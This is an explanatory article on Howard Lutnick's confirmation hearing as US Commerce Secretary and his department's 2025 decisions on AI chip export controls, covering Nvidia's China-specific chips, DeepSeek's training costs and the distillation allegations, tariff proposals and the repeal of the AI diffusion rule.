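# Howard Lutnick's confirmation hearing and early positions on AI chips and China

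## The nomination and the state of chip controls in January 2025

Howard Lutnick, an American financier, has been US Secretary of Commerce since February 2025. His department decides which advanced computer chips American companies may sell to China. According to *Nomination of Howard Lutnick, Nominee to Be Secretary, U.S. Department of Commerce* (2025), the Senate Commerce Committee's official record of his confirmation hearing, he spent 41 years at the Wall Street firm Cantor Fitzgerald. He became its chief executive in 1991 and its chairman in 1996, and rebuilt it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 658 of its employees. In 2024 he co-chaired Donald Trump's presidential transition team.

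Trump announced the nomination on 19 November 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee questioned Lutnick on 29 January 2025 and approved him on 5 February by 16 votes to 12. The full Senate confirmed him on 18 February by 51 to 45, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Congratulates Howard Lutnick on Senate Confirmation*, and he took the oath three days later. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania was the only Democrat to support him in committee, and no Democrat voted for him on the floor, as Quiñones reported in *Senate confirms Lutnick along party lines* (2025). Lutnick still held the post in December 2026, when the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would testify before the Senate Banking Committee. The testimony is about how technology from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reached China despite American restrictions, according to The National's *US Commerce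 Secretary Howard Lutnick agrees to testify before Congress on Nvidia* (2026).

### What a Commerce Secretary controls

Most of the department's power over AI lies in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls. These rules forbid sending certain goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. BIS is small for this job. Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, said in 2024 that its budget was the same as a decade earlier, while licence requests had doubled. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised this with Lutnick in a written question after the hearing. He replied that proper resourcing is "critical" and left the amount for discussion with Congress (Senate Commerce Committee, *Democratic Questions for the Record*, 2025).

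The Secretary also oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards laboratory. NIST cannot prohibit anything, but it has influence through the technical standards that companies adopt and, under President Biden, through the AI Safety Institute, a NIST body that tested advanced models.

In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress also gave the department $39 billion for grants to companies that build chip factories in the United States, and $11 billion for research and related programmes. Axios noted on the eve of the hearing that Trump preferred tariffs and tax incentives. Lutnick called the grants "an excellent downpayment" on bringing chip manufacturing back to the United States, but wanted to review them.

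### How the controls on AI chips worked

An exporter who needs a licence applies to BIS, describing the product, the buyer and the intended use. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, then approves, refuses or attaches conditions. For the strongest AI chips bound for Chinese companies, officials started from a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement was in practice a ban.

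BIS has two main ways of deciding which exports need a licence. The first is a performance threshold, a published technical limit. Any chip that reaches it needs a licence for export to the listed countries, whoever the buyer is. The second is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled American goods without a licence. An entry can cover even ordinary items that other firms in the same country buy freely. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, has been on the list since 2019. Chip designers can get around the threshold by building chips that fall just below it, and a listed company can get around the list by buying through a firm with another name.

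Nvidia did the latter twice. On 7 October 2022 BIS imposed a licence requirement on chips that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and reach a computing score of 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its link speed is exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions, as did its much faster successor, the H100.

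Because the controls covered only chips that met both thresholds, Nvidia needed to lower only one. It designed the H800 for China, matching the H100's computing speed for AI work but cutting the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange intermediate results, so slower links leave processors idle. But skilled engineers can arrange the work to hide much of the delay, and the H800 was otherwise close to the best chip on the market. Nvidia sold it lawfully in China for most of 2023.

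BIS closed that route on 17 October 2023 by dropping the condition on link speed, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. The H800 scores about 15,800. BIS also introduced performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from assembling a powerful system out of many small chips. It set a second band below the main limit, for which exporters had to notify BIS before shipping to China. A chip fell into this band with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

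Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It sits just under both lines.

| Nvidia chip | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Computing score | Licence for China under the 2022 rule | Licence for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | No | Yes |
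| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | No | No |

The H20 has roughly 15 per cent of the H100's score for computing speed, but it has more memory, and that memory is faster. BIS had not limited the amount or speed of memory in a finished processor. Nvidia also restored the link speed to the full 900 gigabytes per second, since it no longer counted under the rules. Running a model strains a chip differently from training one. When a model produces text, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so a chip with modest computing speed and fast memory can serve users well. BIS had designed the control around training, so it left a good deal of room for running models. This became more important as developers turned to models that generate long chains of reasoning before they answer.

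In January 2025, a Chinese company could still buy the H20 without a licence and keep using any H800s it had bought before the 2023 rule took effect. American chips in a Chinese laboratory were therefore not proof that anyone had broken the law. Possession in China pointed to smuggling or some other evasion only for chips such as the H100, and a Chinese firm could rent computing time on even those in a data centre abroad. In its last weeks, the Biden administration tried to close more of these gaps, mainly through the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which set worldwide licensing terms and country limits for advanced chips.

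### The week of the hearing

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before answering. It performed close to the best comparable American model then on sale, and anyone could download it. A month earlier, DeepSeek had reported training the model R1 was built on with about two thousand H800 chips, for a few million dollars in computing time. On Monday 27 January, as investors reacted, Nvidia lost about 17 per cent of its market value, close to $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any American company.

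Cantwell raised it at the start of the hearing two days later, telling Lutnick that his responsibility for export controls "just got a lot bigger yesterday" (she was off by one day). The fall in Nvidia's shares was less directly connected to export controls than she implied. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips than expected, which would have been a reasonable fear with or without the controls. Whether DeepSeek's success meant that the controls had failed was a separate question, and the answer depended heavily on which chips the company had used and when it had bought them.

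In a memorandum on "America First" trade policy, also dated 20 January, Trump ordered the Secretaries of State and Commerce to review the export control system, with results due by 1 April. They were to advise on changes in light of rival powers' conduct and look for loopholes through which those powers were getting strategic technology. Cantwell took this as confirmation that Lutnick would make the decisions. The review also gave Lutnick a convenient reason to say little. When she asked in writing how he would get AI export controls right, he pointed to the review, said he could not speak to it before his confirmation, and called the issue "a top priority".

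### Conflicts of interest

Lutnick filed a 92-page financial disclosure, according to CBS News' *Billionaire Howard Lutnick to divest corporate holdings to assume commerce secretary post*. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Lists 800 Firms in Complex Billionaire Ethics Filing* (2025) reported that he had a role in at least 800 legal entities. Much of the questioning concerned cryptocurrency, but three of his business ties bear on chips and China.

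On the day of the hearing, the advocacy group Accountable.US published *Hearing Highlights*, a press release that put Cantor Fitzgerald's "holdings connected to" Nvidia at almost $1.2 billion, the firm's second-largest position, and called this a billion-dollar stake. The number comes from a quarterly filing. On the standard quarterly form for such holdings, Form 13F, investment managers report options alongside shares and value each option at the full price of the shares it covers, which is usually far more than the option cost. Put options, which gain value when the share price falls, add to the total just as shares do, while short positions do not appear. Accountable.US gave no split between shares and options, so its figure does not show how much Cantor stood to gain from a rise in Nvidia's price, let alone how much Lutnick did. It is fair evidence only that his firm had large dealings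 in the securities of a company whose sales he was about to regulate.

The Chinese ties are better documented. BGC Group, a brokerage that Cantor controls, has a joint venture in Beijing with the state-owned China Credit Trust, and Cantor has helped Chinese companies sell shares in the United States, according to Dawn's *Howard Lutnick’s China ties draw fire after Trump taps him*. Swanson and Farrell reviewed the disclosure forms for the *New York Times* and found Lutnick listed as chair or executive of at least four firms with ties to China. The main worry was Chinese influence rather than greed, since BGC's third of the joint venture was worth only about $28 million. Kathleen Clark, a professor of government ethics whom Cantwell quoted in her written questions, thought the arrangement might give the Chinese government leverage over the person deciding what it could buy.

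Cantwell also asked about the Lutnick family trusts, which held investments in companies developing AI and autonomous drones. Lutnick had agreed to resign as trustee, but his relatives would remain the beneficiaries. She asked whether he would do anything beyond the ethics agreement to reassure the public. He replied that he would follow the applicable ethics laws on the advice of the department's ethics office. He repeated this sentence when she asked how his Chinese partnerships would be kept from influencing him, and again when she asked whether he would avoid discussing China policy with his former partners.

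At the hearing he had gone much further, promising to sell "all of my business interests, all of my assets, everything" within 90 days of confirmation, after which "someone else" would lead the companies. On 19 May 2025, the day of the deadline, Cantor Fitzgerald (2025) announced that Lutnick had agreed to transfer his ownership of the firm to trusts for his adult children, with his son Brandon, by then chairman and chief executive, as controlling trustee. He had also agreed to sell his shares in BGC and in Newmark, a property company that Cantor controls, and to give up all economic benefit from the three firms as of 16 May. The Cantor transfer still needed regulatory approval.

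While he waited, the White House gave him a waiver, dated 8 July. According to NOTUS's *The White House Has Given Howard Lutnick a 'Limited' Waiver*, he could work on general policy that might affect the three companies, but not on matters in which one of them was a party, and he could not meet their representatives. The transfer closed on 6 October, 140 days late, when BGC Group (2025) reported that he no longer owned any of its securities. The delay is the smaller discrepancy, since he had signed away the income in May and regulators set the pace. The larger one is that "someone else" turned out to be his sons, though senators had some warning because Bloomberg Law had reported before the hearing that he was leaving this possibility open.

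The arrangement satisfies the main federal conflict-of-interest statute, which treats the holdings of a spouse or minor child as the official's own but not those of an adult child. The arrangement does little to address the underlying concern. In December 2025, two Democratic members of Congress and two colleagues asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate (Warren and Dean, 2025). They noted that Newmark arranges leases for AI data centres, and cited press reports that Lutnick had pressed the United Arab Emirates to build data centres in America in return for looser chip controls. Their letter documents an overlap between his official work and his family's business, but contains no evidence that this overlap changed any of his decisions on chip exports. The White House maintains that he has complied with the law.

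## The testimony on DeepSeek, Nvidia chips and tariffs

Lutnick's answers about DeepSeek grew harsher as the hearing went on. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, Deb Fischer of Nebraska was the first to ask how he would handle Chinese threats in technology markets. Lutnick replied that he took "a very jaundiced view of China". He said DeepSeek had relied on Meta's open platform and ran on Nvidia chips, "which they bought tons of, and they found their ways around it". When Todd Young of Indiana asked about American research leaking abroad, Lutnick said DeepSeek had worked "dirt cheap" by using what it had taken, stolen or "leveraged" from the United States. Ted Budd of North Carolina mentioned that DeepSeek had allegedly trained on older chips that complied with the export rules. Lutnick did not believe that everything had been done legitimately, and said "They stole things,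 they broke in, they have taken our IP." He told John Curtis of Utah, who doubted that the model was as cheap as DeepSeek claimed, that "it is easy to be cheaper if you steal it".

Lutnick testified that DeepSeek got its Nvidia chips by evading export controls, depended on Meta's models, and stole American intellectual property. He offered no evidence for these claims, and no senator asked for any. Based on them, he proposed backing export controls with tariffs.

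### The chips and the training bill

DeepSeek did train on Nvidia chips, and it said so openly. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by the company's engineers, reports that V3, which DeepSeek later turned into R1, was trained on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek gives the total as 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), or about 57 days on that many chips. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the training cost roughly $5.6 million.

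The arithmetic supports the low cost that Curtis doubted. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but as a mixture-of-experts model it uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or fragment of a word). Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the job needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. To finish it in the reported 2.788 million GPU-hours, each chip had to average about 327 trillion operations per second. This is a third of the H800's peak speed at 16-bit precision, an ordinary rate for a large training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for training cost to estimate about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure.

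The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, 11 times as many as DeepSeek's model, on about the same amount of text. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, also about 11 times as many as the 37 billion DeepSeek's model uses. So the mixture-of-experts design accounts for nearly all of the saving. Google researchers had published on that design years earlier, and anyone could use it.

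But the $5.6 million covers only one successful run. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes DeepSeek's caveat that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips, which would have cost tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek disclosed in *Nature* in September 2025 that turning V3 into R1 took another $294,000 of computing time. "Dirt cheap" fairly describes only the final run, and comparing that run's cost with an American laboratory's whole budget would make the gap look suspicious.

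### Whether DeepSeek evaded the controls

DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024, after BIS restricted the H800, but could lawfully use any H800s it had bought before October 2023. If DeepSeek got its chips that way, then Nvidia, rather than DeepSeek, found a way around the controls.

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, made nearly this argument to Lutnick five days after the hearing, but drew a harsher conclusion. In a letter of 3 February published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), they called DeepSeek "an export control failure". They wrote that the 2022 rule had contained "a major loophole", that Nvidia and other chipmakers had lobbied to delay its closure for over a year, and that Chinese companies had used the time to stockpile H800s. They added that DeepSeek "should not have been able to acquire" its chips. This is a reasonable complaint about policy, but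 it is easy to misread as an accusation of lawbreaking. The senators' own account of the loophole explains how the purchase could have been legal.

They were more careful about what better rules would have achieved. With timely controls, they thought, DeepSeek would probably not have been able to train R1 "as effectively". High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had reportedly bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the 2022 controls. On speed alone, 2,048 H800s match about 6,500 A100s, so DeepSeek might have managed a slower, less efficient version of the same run on those A100s, which no later rule could have taken away.

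The evidence that DeepSeek evaded export controls concerns other chips. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Having 10,000 H100s would suggest smuggling unless they were in data centres abroad, and SemiAnalysis believed the chips were spread across several locations. But it presented the number as its belief and did not document any purchase. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get more. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

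Nvidia has an obvious interest in that answer. A month earlier its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips, but American prosecutors have since produced some. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling scheme involving at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips, including H100s. The case makes the official's allegation more believable but doesn't confirm it. The best-supported account is still that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. It probably bought them legally, though it has published no purchase records to confirm this.

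### Meta's open models

Lutnick told Fischer that Meta's free release of its Llama models' parameters had helped DeepSeek. Taken literally, the claim is wrong for V3 and R1, the models that caused the alarm, because neither contains Llama's parameters. DeepSeek trained V3 from scratch, and it built R1 on V3, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) confirms.

DeepSeek used R1 to improve Meta's Llama models, the reverse of what Lutnick described. The company had R1 write out a large number of worked answers and used them to train existing open models, some from the Chinese company Alibaba and two from Meta. It released the resulting small models alongside R1. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the larger of the two Meta-based models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, beat OpenAI's o1-mini at coding and mathematical reasoning.

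Lutnick was right in a looser sense. DeepSeek's first general-purpose language model, released in November 2023, largely copied Llama's architecture, though not its parameters. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in the week of the hearing that DeepSeek had benefited from open research and open source, including Llama. None of this was illicit, because Meta had published the material for anyone to use and BIS did not control it. Stopping it would have required restricting what American companies may publish, which Lutnick did not propose.

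### Distillation, hacking and smuggling

"They stole things, they broke in" could refer to several different acts. Smuggling chips violates export law but doesn't take intellectual property. Hacking means entering a company's systems to copy code or model parameters. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, doesn't require a break-in, because a customer can collect the outputs through an ordinary account. Eric Schmitt of Missouri was the only senator to name distillation. He thought DeepSeek might have asked American models a million questions and essentially copied them. Lutnick told Schmitt that his points were very well made but did not respond to this one.

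The accusation of distillation had some support. The day before the hearing, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of this, but did not publish it. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models, so the conduct it suspected was a breach of contract rather than an intrusion. Lutnick's claim that "they broke in" is the least supported part of his testimony.

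DeepSeek's published method for R1 makes it unlikely that distillation produced the model's main advance. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The model attempted problems, and a program rewarded it when its final answer matched the known one or its code ran correctly. Its score on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. This procedure needs no worked examples from another model, and OpenAI was hiding the full reasoning of its o1 model from customers anyway.

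V3 is different because a base model learns from whatever text its makers collect. DeepSeek acknowledged in the *Nature* paper that the web pages it had trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied deliberately adding such text in the last stage of V3's main training. Outsiders cannot check the denial without the training data. Even if the denial is false, distillation would help explain V3's quality much more than it would explain the low computing cost, which follows from the model's design.

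Later accusations by two of DeepSeek's competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, have been more specific. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, said that DeepSeek had collected more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. It accused two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing the same on a larger scale. In a memorandum to the House of Representatives' committee on China that month, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions.

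Lutnick's suspicion about distillation therefore looks more plausible now than when he voiced it. But a company's later conduct is weak evidence of how it trained a model in 2024, and the claim that V3 or R1 depended on American outputs is still an allegation. Distillation is also not illegal in itself, so by saying "steal", Lutnick assumed an answer to a legal question that no court had been asked to decide in DeepSeek's case at the time.

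### Backing export controls with tariffs

Lutnick told Budd that export controls "not backed by tariffs" were like a game of whack-a-mole, in which the United States blocks one route and China finds another. He had already promised Fischer to "empower BIS with tariffs", adding, "When we say no, the answer has got to be no." Dan Sullivan of Alaska asked in a written question how he would stop American technology from reaching Iran. Lutnick replied that he intended strong enforcement "to be a hallmark of my tenure", but did not mention tariffs.

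He did not explain how the tariffs would work, but the logic is easy to reconstruct. When BIS refuses a licence, it blocks one sale, but the buyer can try again through a broker in another country, and the Chinese government loses nothing by ignoring this. A tariff can apply to all imports from China. The United States imported about $439 billion of goods from China in 2024, so an extra 10 per cent tariff would come to $44 billion a year if the volume of trade held steady. By comparison, ten thousand smuggled H100s, at perhaps $30,000 each, are worth $300 million. If Beijing believed that large-scale smuggling would lead to such a tariff, it would have a strong reason to police its own companies. It is also far better placed to do so than BIS, which cannot easily track a chip after it leaves the first buyer.

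This is a serious argument, and the weakness of BIS makes it more so. DeepSeek is a poor example of it, though. If the company bought its H800s while they were legal, nobody had said no, and a tariff would have punished China for obeying the rule as written. Warren and Hawley do not mention tariffs in their letter. Their remedies were changes to the controls themselves:

- strengthen the AI diffusion rule
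- restrict the H20
- make American companies check more carefully who their customers are
- put the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT on the Entity List

They quoted back to Lutnick his line about saying no and asked for answers by 18 February. The Senate confirmed him on that day.

A tariff threat also works only if the United States is willing to lift the tariff when China complies. Once officials are discussing what China must do for lower tariffs, Chinese negotiators can ask what would get them looser chip controls, and they have things to offer or withhold, such as rare-earth minerals. An export control is supposed to rest on a judgment that a chip is too dangerous to sell to a rival. If the control can be traded for soybean purchases, that judgment was either wrong or has been set aside. Lutnick would answer that the United States has more leverage because China needs the American market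 more. That may be true of trade as a whole, but it does not keep chip controls out of the negotiations, as the department's decisions later in 2025 would test.

Lutnick's other tariff plans create a further difficulty. He wanted high duties on China anyway, to bring manufacturing home and to answer unfair treatment. A tariff kept in place for those reasons cannot also serve as a threat against smuggling, since China would face it whether or not it cooperated. Only an additional tariff could do that, and he named neither a rate nor a trigger. When Maria Cantwell asked in writing which legal powers the department would use for across-the-board tariffs, he answered "any and all authorities at its disposal". The choice of law later mattered a good deal, because in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the emergency-powers act behind many of Trump's country-wide tariffs did not authorise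 tariffs. That left trade laws that either require an investigation first or cap the rate and its duration.

### The wider tariff plan and prices

Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota preferred tariffs on selected goods. Lutnick wanted them "across the board", set country by country. He argued that a tariff on one product invites a tariff on another ("We pick avocados, they pick white corn"), so farmers would suffer in every round. His argument assumes that a country hit by a general tariff will not retaliate against farm goods, but recent history suggested otherwise. Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin cited the Agriculture Department's estimate that American farmers lost $27 billion in exports in 2018 and 2019, largely because of the tariff conflict with China.

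Andy Kim of New Jersey asked why the administration was not concentrating on China, since it would need its allies against an economy that large. Lutnick agreed that Chinese tariffs "should be the highest" but said that Europe was also taking advantage of the United States. He treated the tariffs then threatened against Canada and Mexico separately, telling Gary Peters of Michigan that they were meant to make the two countries close their borders to migrants and fentanyl and would not take effect if the countries acted. The general tariffs would follow studies due around April. The Canada and Mexico tariffs are the clearest model of what he had in mind for chips, a penalty on all of a country's trade until its government does something unrelated to trade.

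Baldwin asked Lutnick to commit that prices would not rise. He conceded that the price of one product might, but called the idea that tariffs cause inflation "nonsense", arguing that India and China had the most tariffs and no inflation. He was wrong about both tariffs and inflation. Consumer prices in India rose by about 5 per cent in 2024, and China's average tariff, around 7.5 per cent, is not among the world's highest. Even with correct numbers, the comparison would prove little, because inflation measures how fast prices are rising, and a tariff that has been in place for years is already reflected in prices. A better test is what happens to prices when a country raises its tariffs.

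Bernie Moreno of Ohio made a better case for Lutnick's side by pointing out that inflation was low in Trump's first term, even though tariffs rose. But those increases covered a much smaller share of imports than the tariffs Lutnick was defending. Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware cited an estimate by the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington research group, that Trump's proposal could cost middle-class families $2,600 a year. Curtis worried about small importers, which cannot change suppliers quickly, and Lutnick promised to consider them in the studies.

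The tariffs of 2025 appear to have raised inflation, although the headline rate alone might suggest that Lutnick was right. Annual inflation was 3.0 per cent in January 2025, fell to 2.3 per cent in April and was back at 3.0 per cent in September, with nothing like the surge of 2022. Alberto Cavallo of Harvard and two colleagues matched daily prices at large American retailers to the tariff on each product. They estimated that by September the tariffs had added about 0.7 percentage points to the consumer price index. Without that modest effect, inflation would have been nearer 2 per cent than 3.

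## The diffusion rule and the first months of export control decisions

At the hearing Lutnick talked about keeping American chips from China, but the largest export control decision waiting for him concerned almost every other country. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended chip licensing to most of the world. Exporters had until 15 May to comply (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), so Lutnick had just under three months from his confirmation to keep the rule, change it or drop it.

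### How the rule worked

BIS sorted countries into three groups, which the law firm Perkins Coie lists in full. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could keep buying chips without limit. The near-ban stayed in place for China, Russia, Iran and about 20 other places. Every other country fell into a middle group with a national cap.

BIS expressed the cap as a total computing score of 790 million per country for 2025 to 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap equals about 50,000 H100s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that the H20 did not count towards the cap because it falls below the control threshold. A government could double its country's cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States.

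The national cap was looser than it sounds, because some companies could buy chips that did not count against it. A company that met American security standards could apply for its own allowance of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In effect, BIS was rationing chips to unvetted buyers and offering far more to anyone who accepted its conditions on cybersecurity, staff and ownership. It also considered the nationality of a buyer's ultimate parent company as well as the buyer's address. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* gives the example of Volvo, the Swedish carmaker whose majority owner is Chinese.

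Small orders, up to a total score of 26.9 million per buyer per year (about 1,700 H100s), needed no licence and did not count against the cap. *New BIS License Type C75*, a notice to exporters, describes such quantities as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". DeepSeek had just made that hard to believe, because its final training run for V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which 1,700 H100s could complete in about 68 days. BIS did not offer the exemption to buyers in China, but a front company in Southeast Asia could have tried to use it.

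The rule also covered model weights (parameters). Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, so controls on chips alone leave a gap. BIS required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times what V3 needed, but exempted models whose developers publish their weights. The control would therefore not have covered Meta's open models, which Lutnick blamed for helping DeepSeek.

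### The case for the rule and the objections

The Biden White House argued that the rule would stop smuggling through third countries, keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and its closest allies, and still let "the world's AI" run on American technology. Anthropic agreed. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the new administration to keep the rule, strengthen it, and lower the limit for orders that need no licence. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if they have fewer chips, but the arithmetic above supports its point about small orders.

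Nvidia, with the opposite interest, called the rule "misguided" on the day of its release. It said BIS was trying to control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers, and that buyers would turn to other suppliers. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) made a similar argument about governments, predicting that a "two-tiered world order" would produce the opposite of what Washington intended.

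In the short run, buyers had few other suppliers. Jeffrey Kessler, by then head of BIS, told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, nearly all for Chinese customers. The objection is stronger over the three years of the cap, which is long enough for a government to start planning to do without American chips.

The allies' complaint was harder to answer, because only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 favoured countries. The European Commission said on the day of release that the Union was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Poland, a NATO member left in the middle group, also protested. BIS had divided a single market in which goods move freely, which was insulting and awkward to enforce. *Computational Resource Control*, a paper from the New Delhi institute MP-IDSA, notes that Singapore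 was in the same group as Yemen.

### What Lutnick committed to

The rule seems not to have come up by name at the hearing, where Cantwell asked about AI exports in general. In written questions, she asked whether Lutnick was reviewing the rule and how he would take account of the public comments that BIS was collecting until May. He cited Trump's memorandum of 20 January and promised "appropriate action in due course". When she asked what would happen to the rule, he said he was "not in a position to predict the outcome".

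His other answers in the Senate Commerce Committee's record are just as guarded. He reminded Cantwell that Trump had asked for increases in BIS funding throughout his first term. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked how many more staff and how much more money the bureau needed, and Lutnick said he would review its needs closely. When Tammy Duckworth of Illinois mentioned an Iranian drone, downed in Ukraine, that contained parts from more than a dozen Western companies, he said he would review the bureau's powers.

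Hickenlooper also asked how Lutnick would balance protecting technology with keeping American companies competitive. Lutnick called this "a central question moving forward" and said he would collect views from Congress, industry and the public. This procedural commitment was one of the few he made on export controls in his answers to Democrats. The pending review was a fair reason for caution, but tariffs were also under review, and he had given his opinions on them freely.

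### March and April: tighter controls

| Date in 2025 | Decision | Effect on controls |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | BIS adds 80 organisations to the Entity List | Tighter |
| 9 April | The government requires a licence to sell the H20 to China | Tighter |
| 13 May | BIS drops the diffusion rule | Looser |
| 13 May | BIS issues guidance on Huawei chips and diversion | Tighter, through warnings |
| Late May | BIS restricts chip-design software for China | Tighter |
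| 2 July | BIS lifts the software restriction | Looser |
| 14 July | Nvidia announces that it will get H20 licences | Looser |

Trump chose Kessler, a trade lawyer who had worked at the department in his first term, to run BIS. The day before Kessler's hearing on 27 February, Elizabeth Warren asked him in a letter to strengthen the diffusion rule and restrict the H20 (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She also asked whether he would ever relax controls on semiconductors "at the behest of President Xi Jinping", recalling that Trump had eased penalties on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 at Xi's request. The Senate confirmed Kessler on 13 March.

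Lutnick described his position at the annual BIS conference from 18 to 20 March. He told exporters not to put a little extra profit ahead of national security, promised tougher enforcement, and said that export controls would become part of trade deals. In March, including export controls in trade deals sounded like a plan to make other countries adopt America's restrictions, but it could also mean that the US was willing to give up some restrictions in return for trade concessions.

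The Entity List additions of 25 March fit the tougher reading. More than 50 of the 80 organisations were Chinese, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and six subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur. BIS had listed Inspur itself in 2023, so for two years a supplier refused permission to sell to the parent could try a subsidiary instead. Warren had asked Kessler to extend every listing to subsidiaries automatically. BIS adopted such a rule in September 2025, covering firms at least half owned by listed companies, then suspended it for a year in November as part of a trade truce with China. The March additions did not include CXMT, the memory-chip maker that Warren and Hawley had raised with Lutnick in February.

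Lutnick publicly took credit for the March additions. A committee of officials from several departments, chaired by Commerce, decides who goes on the list, so the additions came through the department's usual process. There is no sign that the White House directed them or that Lutnick picked the names.

The H20 decision was less orderly. On 15 April, Nvidia told investors that the government had informed it on 9 April that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed. BIS imposed it by writing to the company, which requires no public comment and takes effect at once. This closed the gap in the rules that Nvidia had used to design the chip. According to Nvidia, the government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

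Nvidia could not easily sell the H20 outside China, so it warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The final charge was lower, at $4.5 billion, because Nvidia could reuse some materials. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the restriction, about a tenth of its revenue.

On the day the government told Nvidia about the H20 restriction, NPR reported that the White House had abandoned plans to restrict the chip after Jensen Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. Either the report was wrong or the plans changed very quickly. A Commerce spokesman said the department was acting on "the President's directive", which suggests that Lutnick carried out the decision rather than made it.

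### May: the end of the diffusion rule

By spring the administration had signalled it would repeal the rule and replace it with something simpler, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. BIS announced the repeal on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS would publish a formal rescission later, would not enforce the rule in the meantime, and would eventually issue a replacement. By the end of 2025 BIS had published neither the rescission nor the replacement.

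The deadline for public comments was also 15 May, and Lutnick's department announced its decision before the comment period closed. Cantwell had asked Lutnick how he would take those comments into account, and he had promised Hickenlooper to gather views from the public. The department had already heard from the main companies, including Anthropic, so the early announcement may have made no difference, but it is hard to reconcile with his promise to Hickenlooper.

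BIS dropped the diffusion rule before anyone had to comply with it, so it lifted no restriction that was in effect. The older rules still required licences for chip exports to the Gulf states, for example, but not to Singapore or Malaysia. Those two countries mattered for smuggling, and the diffusion rule would have controlled large orders from them. This was the rule's most useful part, and BIS did not replace it with anything comparable.

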